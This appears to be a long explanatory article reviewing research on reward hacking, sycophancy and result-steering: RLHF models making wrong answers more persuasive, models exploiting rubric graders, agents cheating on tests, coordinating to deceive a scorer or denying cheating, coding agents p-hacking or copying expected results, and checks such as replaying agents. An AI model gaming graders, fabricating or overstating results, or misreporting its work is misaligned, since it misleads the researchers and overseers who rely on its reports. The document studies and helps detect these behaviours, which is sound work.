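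Sycophancy is easy to notice if you know the right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings or predictions of those ratings, also makes wrong answers more convincing to people who have to work out the truth themselves. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

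Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the questions, depending on the preference model, and by 14 points for the programs. Correctness hardly changed. To see whether wrong answers had become more persuasive, the researchers looked only at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one of the preference models, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers to questions before training and 65% afterwards. For programs, the increase was 18 points.

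The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence from the passage. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. This partly reflects how the researchers set the reward. Evaluators in a pilot study had tested each program with only two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This imitates a hurried reviewer fairly well, but a developer who used better tests would get better programs. The models were also very small by current standards, and for a more capable model, being right might have been an easier way to earn the reward.

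### Training against a rubric

Developers now often use another language model as the grader and give it a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The grader checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A rubric for a question about the sleeping pill might give 5 points for warning of morning drowsiness, 3 for saying that alcohol makes it worse, and 2 for suggesting that the user talk to a pharmacist. An answer that covers everything except alcohol would score 0.7.

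A rubric seems harder to exploit than a general impression of quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), which is much more expensive to run. They kept everything else the same.

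Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the answers against the same rubrics. Their verdicts played no part in the training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

To measure how much of the model's progress was genuine, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but did not accept it 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

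exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges say that the answers don't meet four of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

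By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the weak grader's new credit was for things that all three judges said the answers didn't do. The true share may be higher, because a case was left out if even one judge disagreed. Models two and four times as large, trained with the same weak grader, also started at about 39% and rose by a similar amount.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model is exploiting the grader more. The model's answers vary, so the grader will newly credit some criteria by chance, and many of these will be borderline cases that it gets wrong. Once real improvement slows, these cases make up more of the new credit, so the rate rises even if the grader makes no more mistakes than before.

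Other results in the study don't have this problem. With the weak grader, the panel's score levelled off and then began to fall while the training score kept rising almost to the end, so someone watching only the training score would have had no reason to stop training.

HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. Over the next 250 steps, more than half of its training, its score fell to 0.277, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

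The graders made three fairly ordinary kinds of mistake. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit to an answer that met only some of them, such as one that warned about drowsiness but didn't advise against driving. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related point as the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

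Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely the same model would be to write those answers without it. The more the model has learned about what good answers contain, the less difference the rubric makes to that likelihood. With the weak grader, this difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

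### When the rubric is the problem

A better grader makes fewer mistakes in applying the rubric, but the rubric itself may describe a good answer poorly. To test this, the researchers had the same three judges compare the original chat model's answers with its answers after medical training with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

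On a 7-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had become almost three times as long. The original model also won in the other three runs, though the trained model won 37.6% of the comparisons in the run with the strong grader on science questions.

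The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or for leaving something out. It is easy to list ten facts that an answer about sleeping pills should mention, but nobody can list every false statement it might contain. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the other criteria fell slightly. If a model adds twelve relevant claims and two are wrong, such a rubric will mostly reward it for adding them, despite the errors.

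The comparison without the rubric wasn't quite neutral, because the researchers told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but judges told to value thoroughness might have rated the trained model higher. The researchers also checked the judges against human experts only on single criteria, not on overall preferences, and did only one training run per setting. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of every change, and most patients would presumably want a shorter answer with fewer errors.

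### Planting a known bias

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer the graders' weaknesses from disagreements with other models, whereas Wang and colleagues planted the bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with a grader that marked answers against a rubric. They added a bonus whenever a second grader detected a particular feature, which was either certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

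The researchers tested each of the four biases on instruction-following prompts and on health questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the special format in the health answers. The researchers suspect that the model produced these features so rarely in those tasks that training had almost nothing to reinforce. So a biased grader doesn't always produce a biased model, at least not within one training run.

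Timing also varied widely. The model began to exploit blessings in health answers after 68 steps and self-praise after 460. Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training were exploited sooner, because training reinforced them along with the good work until the model produced them often enough to collect the bonus regularly. Self-praise was more common in bad answers at first and took longest to spread. This pattern rests on only six runs, but if it holds more widely, developers should worry first about features that usually go with quality, such as a clear structure, because a model will start exploiting them soonest.

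The damage also depended on the bias. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and ordinary training raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words still raised it to 44.4, but a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, well below the original score. Planted biases are cruder than natural ones, and the "clean" part of the score came from a language model that must have had biases of its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a model picks up a bias than of how much harm a typical grader does.

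### Why no intent is needed

The training program only raises the probability of outputs that scored well. This does not require the model to have a representation of the grader or a goal of pleasing it.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe a similar process among scientists in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. In their computer model, laboratories compete to publish. A lab that puts less effort into each study finishes more studies and gets more false positives, and because positive results are easier to publish, it publishes more. Old labs close, and new ones copy the methods of successful labs. Over many generations, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Appeals to honesty wouldn't help either, because the labs are already honest and the careless ones still get copied.

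Reinforcement, like the spread of methods between labs, involves variation, a score and copying of whatever scored well. Careless labs win partly by publishing more papers, but a model gets one score per answer and gains nothing from writing more of them, so training favors answers that look good. Training is also much faster. Methods take years to spread between labs, while each of Mahmoud's main runs took about a day and a half.

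Models can also plan around a grader, not only pick up habits of style. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Where the remaining errors are

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute extend the argument to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers hope to hand much of this research to AI agents. Some of it is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. It is much harder to tell whether a model that passed an honesty test will be honest in real use, and Bowkis and colleagues think people's judgement on such questions is systematically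 flawed.

Training a model on reviewers' verdicts makes the mistakes they catch rarer, because those mistakes lower the score. It doesn't reduce the mistakes reviewers miss, and may make those more common if they make the work look better. The remaining mistakes will therefore be mostly the kinds that reviewers don't notice.

This is correct, but it doesn't yet show that training makes things worse. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which a reviewer would catch 80, and training removes 60 of those 80. The errors he would miss now make up half of the total instead of a fifth, but there are still 20 of them, so a reader of the reviewed reports is no worse off.

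For that to happen, training must also add hidden errors, for instance by rewarding a conclusion that is stronger than the evidence, or reviewers must rely on visible errors as a clue to hidden ones. A referee who finds three arithmetic slips will check everything else more carefully. If training has removed the slips, he may trust a report that is just as unreliable as before.

The study by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence for the stronger claim. After training, the model was wrong about as often as before, but people accepted more of its wrong answers. Its programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict. However, the evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, and we don't know how many of the errors a careful reviewer would have missed.

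Mahmoud's results don't settle whether errors become harder to spot as training goes on, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest they could. The mix of mistakes that the graders made hardly changed during training, but the analysis covered only errors that the training grader missed and the panel caught. It couldn't show errors shifting from easy to spot to hard to spot, and it left out any that the panel also missed.

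It does show that errors hidden from one evaluator may be obvious to another. This is reassuring if the two have different blind spots, but less so if they learned from the same data or share the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect a lot of overlap, both among AI agents and among human reviewers.

They also argue that the problem will be worse for AI research than for human research, because training optimises AI work for approval more strongly. Nobody has tested this directly. Human authors adapt to referees too, and in Emerson's trial the referees found half as many planted errors when they read the positive version. But a scientist gets perhaps a few dozen referee reports in a decade. In Mahmoud's medical runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts and went through the prompts five times, receiving about a million scores. With that much more feedback, a model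 could plausibly adapt to its grader much more closely than any author adapts to referees.

This matters most when a mistake that passes review can't be corrected later. If an AI agent wrongly concludes that a sleeping pill works, a later trial will probably find the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistake about whether a powerful AI system is safe may be discovered only after developers have released the system, when it could be too late to correct the mistake. Their argument is therefore stronger for AI safety research than for fields where other people can safely repeat the work.

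### How much models differ

Developers' models differ in how often they cheat, even though most developers train on scores of some kind. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that Faisal reports from the same test.

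| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences at the top may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat hardly more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer.

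The test measures only behaviour, so we can't tell from these figures how the differences arose. Developers may have used better graders, penalised cheating directly or trained on tasks with fewer loopholes. The test also counts behaviour other than attempts to fool a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which may have been carelessness. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test.

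A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks may not hold on harder ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. The Redwood Research author whose agents oversold their work found that they typically admitted it immediately, so whether asking directly gets an admission seems to depend on the model and the task.

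## Checking analyses done by AI agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs. Given a dataset and a question, it can clean the data, try several statistical models and write up a conclusion without help. In early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists used coding agents regularly, according to a survey cited in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026).

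An agent's training may have rewarded it for pleasing raters, so it may also try to please a user who hopes for a particular result. It might still be a more neutral analyst than a person, because it has no career to advance and no favourite theory. How far agents favour the result the user wants seems to depend on whether the user asks a neutral question, mentions a belief, or asks for a supportive or striking result.

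### Neutral requests

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. After a neutral request, Claude Code concluded in 2 runs that immigration reduces support for social policy, and Codex did so in 3. A similar share of the human teams, 8 of 72, reached that conclusion.

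Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. About a fifth of its estimates were significant in the hypothesized direction, so an average run contained about ten results that an author looking for support could have put in the abstract. Claude Code usually treated them as part of mixed evidence.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents chose their own analyses and wrote a paper. The researchers read all the code and the models' raw output, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them for negative results. Seven of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking.

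Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking. The worry is fair, because a null result can be an easy way to finish a hard project. The researchers also found five cases where subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge caught all five, but it had specific instructions to double-check their work.

Even a neutral request can reveal the expected answer. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked earlier versions of Claude Code and Codex to reproduce published results from the original data and code. In 10 of the 221 tasks, some of the data or code was missing, so the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents got all ten right when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy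 fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. They tended to take the expected number from the paper and report it as their own result.

The paper raised Claude Code's accuracy on the full set of tasks from 93.4% to 94.5% and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%, probably because it explained how the files fitted together. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the harm precisely, but anyone who wants an independent check should withhold the published results from the agent until it has reported its own.

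### Requests that state a belief

In a second set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to act as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favoured tougher immigration laws. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2 in the first set, and Codex in 4, up from 3. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The average estimate hardly changed for either agent.

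The agents did change their methods; for example, Claude Code included more countries and Codex built more elaborate models. But these changes didn't resemble the choices that distinguished the anti-immigration human teams, and they didn't move the estimates in the expected direction. In one run, Claude Code loosened its rule for what counted as support and then reached a supportive verdict with a p-value of exactly 0.050.

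With only 20 runs per request, the experiment could miss a moderate effect, such as an increase from 10% to 25%, which would matter to anyone relying on the verdict. The prompt also gave the belief to the agent, which is different from a user saying what he hopes to hear.

Allen and Peterson simulated the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of them affected by a merger. They built an effect of the merger into the data, so they knew the right answer, which nobody does for the immigration question. They then asked fourteen models to analyse the data, sometimes with a neutral request and sometimes with cues, unrelated to the evidence, about which result would be welcome.

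The models most likely to reach the right conclusion after a neutral request were often the ones the cues influenced most. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skills may explain both results. A capable analyst knows more defensible ways to analyse the data, so it has more room to choose a convenient one. It may also be better at inferring what the requester wants. They had also considered the opposite possibility, that a capable model would recognise the cues as irrelevant and ignore them.

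Part of this pattern could arise because a model that rarely finds the right answer has few right answers to lose, so it may look stable only because it was wrong from the start. The pattern is still a good reason not to choose an agent on accuracy scores alone, since those scores usually come from neutral questions.

The study is from February 2026, and newer models may behave differently. In November, Gunsilius and colleagues wrote that the latest models seemed to have become robust to steering by assigned personas. That fits the immigration experiment, but assigning a model a persona is different from hinting at what the user wants.

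### Requests for a supportive result

In the third request of the immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues went further and told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that agreed best with the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs ended in a supportive verdict.

| Request | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
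| Favour the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed much the same. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For Codex, both this share (23.4% to 24.7%) and the verdicts barely changed.

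Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to plans that lacked a rule for what would count as support. After the neutral request, 11 of its 20 plans set such a rule in advance, for instance that at least four of six estimates be negative and significant. After the instruction to favour the hypothesis, only 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the other 12 runs ended in support of the hypothesis.

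This can't be the whole explanation, because 18 runs ended in support and only 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must also have ended in support. In some of these runs, the agent stretched its criteria. One agent saw the results and then adopted a new rule based on 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the right direction. Another disregarded a nonsignificant result on a test that its plan required. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. A rule in the plan therefore gives little protection unless someone checks that the conclusion follows it.

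Claude Code was doing what the user had asked, but a later reader who sees the word "supported" and doesn't know about the instruction could be misled.

An agent may also refuse such a request. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which the two agents analysed data from four published political science studies with null or nearly null results. According to Balani and Panda's (2026) summary in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary requests. When the researchers openly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called this scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented the same kind of search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was worse where the study's design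 left more choices open.

Jessica Persano, who worked on the study, describes the result similarly in Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*. She is now testing whether agents behave better if they know someone will publish and review their reasoning. Until that is known, a judge can learn little about an agent from a refusal, since the user can ask again in different words.

The estimates moved in this experiment but not in the immigration one, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate that a run produced, so their figures would hardly change if an agent ran the same analyses and only gave more weight to the favourable ones.

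The same thing happens in real use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta uses for A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing days when the new version had done badly. Some users asked it to find any week with a significant result, or a respectable reason to drop an inconvenient date, and it occasionally did.

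Meta designed the agent so that it couldn't invent numbers. The model only chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary tested code calculates every figure in its reports. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the agent can still correctly calculate a result for a week that somebody picked because it looked good.

Daley and colleagues also point out that agents make each extra comparison almost effortless. An analyst who needed an hour to check each new time window would soon give up, but an agent answers in seconds. A four-week test contains 22 different seven-day periods. If a change has no effect, checking just the four weeks that don't overlap gives about a 19% chance of at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95⁴, if the weeks are independent), and checking the other 18 periods raises it further. The report doesn't include the number of sessions affected, so it provides evidence that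 the problem occurs in practice, but not of how common it is.

Asking an agent to agree with an expected answer can also raise its accuracy, if that answer is right. In the reproduction study, Alizadeh's team told the agents to prioritize matching the published results. According to the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), Codex's accuracy on reproducible tasks rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, while its accuracy on tasks with missing data or code fell from 90% to 60%. The rise from 62.1% probably overstates the gain, because that figure comes from runs without the paper, and an agent has to know the published results to aim for them. Compared with the 65.4% that Codex achieved with the paper, the gain is about 9 points.

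Even that gain doesn't mean the agent analysed the data better. The published number is correct in every reproducible task, so an agent could get a perfect score by copying it each time. Such an agent would be useless as a check, because it would also confirm results that nobody can reproduce.

Users can also bias a model's analysis against a real effect. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of results and asked for a neutral report, an honest one, the strongest positive case, or an extremely critical reading. When the data contained a genuine effect, the critical request led to a wrong conclusion in 29 of 30 reports. These reports gave reasons to distrust the effect, such as the sample size or the suspicious consistency of the results, rather than denying it. On the same data, the request for a positive case led to a wrong conclusion in one of 30 reports.

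When the study was too small to settle the question, the request for a positive case led to errors in all 30 reports, though not the expected ones. Most correctly declined to claim an effect but called the finding a credible null result, which such a small study can't establish. When the summary showed that another variable explained the result, the model made no factual errors with any request, perhaps because a visible, specific flaw leaves less room for interpretation.

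These figures depend on another language model's judgments of the reports. It labelled nearly all the reports in the worst groups as both factually wrong and wrong only in tone, although the second label was meant for reports whose conclusion was right. The results also show factual errors concentrated in three combinations of request and data, while the abstract mentions only two. The third is the critical request with the small study, where 70% of the reports were wrong. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that asking an agent to be ruthless will make it accurate.

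### Requests for a striking result

A user may not care which hypothesis the data support as long as the finding is interesting. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants at four sites. The trial measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, after 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The researchers asked agents to explore the data and report a compelling, defensible finding to motivate the next study.

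Four agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An agent that had chosen its analysis in advance would have reported one in about 5% of cases.

A rate of 54% is what someone would get by running about 15 independent tests on useless data and reporting the best one, according to the formula 1 − 0.95ᵏ for k tests. A rate of 88% would take about 41 tests, and 98% about 76. The agents may have run fewer tests by looking at the averages first and testing only the promising differences, which has a similar effect on the error rate.

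If the 18 combinations of outcome and time were independent, they would give a rate of about 60%. The outcomes are correlated, so the actual rate would be lower. An agent that reaches 98% must also be choosing among subgroups, control variables or ways of defining an outcome.

Some of the agents corrected for multiple tests to account for their search. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents chose which tests to correct for after seeing the data. If an agent looks at 18 outcomes, drops 12 that seem hopeless and corrects for the remaining 6, its correction is too small.

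### Quick checks

A judge should first ask for the whole exchange between the user and the agent, including follow-up questions. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time windows, and for exclusions added or experiments extended after someone saw the results. A judge can check the transcript for the same things. These are acceptable in exploratory work, but the author shouldn't present the result as a test of a hypothesis fixed in advance.

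The judge should also ask how many times the author ran the agent. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of its neutral runs. If that is the true rate, an author who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one supportive report (1 − 0.9¹⁰). He can then submit that report with its neutral prompt, and the transcript will show nothing wrong.

As with an abstract, it helps to decide what would count as support before reading the agent's conclusion. If the agent wrote a plan, the judge can compare the rule in the plan with the one in the conclusion.

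If the data are available, the judge can rerun the agent several times with a neutral request. When the author's agent found support for a claim but nine out of ten neutral runs don't, the author should explain the difference. This only shows that the verdict is unstable, though. The nine runs may share a mistake that the tenth avoided, so somebody still has to compare the analyses.

### Replaying the agent

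Neutral reruns aren't enough to correct a p-value that an agent found by searching. Such a correction is nearly impossible for a human author's p-value, because the author can't forget the data and start again. An agent can start again as often as necessary, and Gunsilius and colleagues use these fresh starts to estimate how much the choice of analysis depended on the result.

Suppose an agent explores the sleeping pill data and reports that the pill helps women fall asleep faster, with p = 0.03. The correction has five steps.

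1. Draw many smaller random samples of patients from the trial, without using any patient twice in the same sample.
2. Run the agent's own code on each sample, always testing whether women fall asleep faster. This is cheap because it doesn't involve the agent.
3. Sort the samples into favourable ones, where the test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less, and unfavourable ones, where it gives a higher value.
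4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on a number of samples from each group, with the original request. Each copy chooses and describes its own analysis, then sees the original description and says whether the two are the same.
5. Compare how often the copies choose the original analysis in the two groups.

If the agent chooses this analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, the result didn't influence its choice and the p-value doesn't need adjusting. If it chooses the analysis much more often when the result looks good, the p-value is too small.

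The size of the correction follows from Bayes' rule. The reader only sees the analysis if the agent chooses it, so the relevant probability is how often a useless pill would do this well *among the cases where the agent chooses this analysis*:

P(p ≤ 0.03, given chosen) = P(p ≤ 0.03) × P(chosen, given p ≤ 0.03) ÷ P(chosen)

For a useless pill and a valid test, P(p ≤ 0.03) is 0.03, which is the reported p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues call the rest of the right-hand side the selection multiplier. It is the chance that the agent chooses the analysis when the result is at least this favourable, divided by its chance of choosing it overall. So:

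corrected p = selection multiplier × reported p

Suppose the copies choose the original analysis on 60% of the favourable samples and 23.7% of the unfavourable ones. With a useless pill, 3% of datasets would be favourable, so the overall chance of choosing the analysis is 0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 23.7%, or about 24.8%. The multiplier is 60 ÷ 24.8 = 2.42, and the corrected p-value is 2.42 × 0.03 = 0.073, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. With the same multiplier, the agent would have needed a reported p-value of about 0.02 or less for the result to stay significant.

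The corrected value is itself an estimate. If it came from 40 replays on favourable samples and 200 on unfavourable ones, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.05 to 0.10. More replays would narrow the interval.

In one of the paper's applications, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search of the immigration data, yet it chose the same analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time, so it needed no correction. Agents sometimes selected strongly for favourable results while saying that they hadn't, so it helps that the method doesn't rely on what an agent says about its motives.

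Gunsilius and colleagues report that the correction brought the false-positive rate in their simulations down to nearly 5%. They contrast the correction with a method by Miao and colleagues, who keep the data fixed, rerun agents with different prompts and ask how unusual the original result is among all the results. That can identify an outlier, but how unusual a result looks depends on which prompts the researcher includes. Adding enough prompts with an extreme view will make an extreme result look normal.

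### What the correction assumes and costs

The correction applies only to a single request written before anyone has seen the data. If a user reads the first result and asks the agent to try again without last Tuesday's data, the user's choice helps select the result, and nobody can replay that choice. The correction therefore doesn't cover the conversations that worried Meta, or an author who runs the agent ten times and keeps the best report.

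The correction relies on the agent's behaviour giving a similar multiplier on small samples and on the full data. This may not hold, because an effect visible among 2,000 people can disappear in a sample of 200. If such an effect draws the agent towards one analysis in the full data, the replays may not reproduce this, and the correction will then be too small. More replays won't help, since they only measure the agent's behaviour on small samples more precisely.

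The agent must also choose the original analysis reasonably often. After a very open request, each copy may find something different. If none of them chooses the original analysis, the correction is unavailable and the method treats the result as not significant. This rule is safe, but it means the method works best when the user has already narrowed the question.

Another assumption, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent", is that the code does what the agent says, and that the agent describes its analysis accurately and recognises when two analyses are the same. This is a lot to assume, given how often agents have overstated their work elsewhere, so a judge should at least read the code and a sample of the analyses the agent matched as the same. For weaker agents, the paper recommends having a stronger agent review the matching.

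The original test must also be valid for an analysis chosen in advance, and the patients or other units must be independent, which rules out time series. The correction deals only with the choice of analysis. It can't fix a study that compares the wrong groups, and it wouldn't have caught Claude Code's supportive verdicts on immigration, where the problem was what the agent concluded from many estimates.

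The replays required 24,542 agent sessions for 102 analyses of data from three published studies, or about 240 per analysis. Choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished code. A short pilot that shows how to divide the replays between favourable and unfavourable samples can reduce the number of replays needed by a factor of three to five.

Few referees will run these replays for a paper they are reviewing unpaid. The author can do it more easily, because he has the data, the exact request and access to the same version of the agent. It makes sense to run them before submission, since the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time a reader has doubts.

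## When the reviewer is a language model

An author whose agent analysed the data may now submit the paper to a conference where another model reviews it. At the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review and at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system they built. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The organisers labelled the reviews as AI-written, and the system gave no scores or recommendations, so people still made every decision.

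### Informal use by referees

Other conferences received AI-written reviews without asking for them. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed reviewers to use language models but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for the result. In its retrospective, ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers submitted 76,139 reviews, too many for people alone to check. The organisers ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-written. The area chairs treated this as one sign of a poor review, much like excessive shortness.

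The AI-detection company Pangram classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). In a similar test on the 2022 conference, nearly all the reviews were classed as human.

Journals tend to be stricter. Elsevier allows referees to use AI to improve the wording of a report they have written themselves, but not to share the manuscript with an AI tool (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). PREreview, a platform for public reviews of papers that have not yet been through a journal, expects people to write the reviews. In *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, Sansing (2026) says that the platform sometimes finds reviews that seem AI-written but don't declare AI use, and that some reviewers who do declare it publish several reviews in quick succession.

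### The experiment at ICML

The 2026 ICML conference had two reviewing policies. One banned any use of language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment comparing the two. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% (1,686 papers) to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

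The ban made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a 6-point scale. The organisers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random, which allowed a comparison of reviews of the same paper. Across 940 papers, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

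This is good evidence that permitting limited help does little harm. It doesn't show that a model judges papers as well as a person, because the permissive policy forbade reviewers to hand over the judgement. The two groups also differed less in their behaviour than in their rules. In a sample of reviews by the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy only affected the 13% of reviews that make up this difference, the confidence interval still allows an effect of about half a point on each (0.071 ÷ 0.128 ≈ 0.55).

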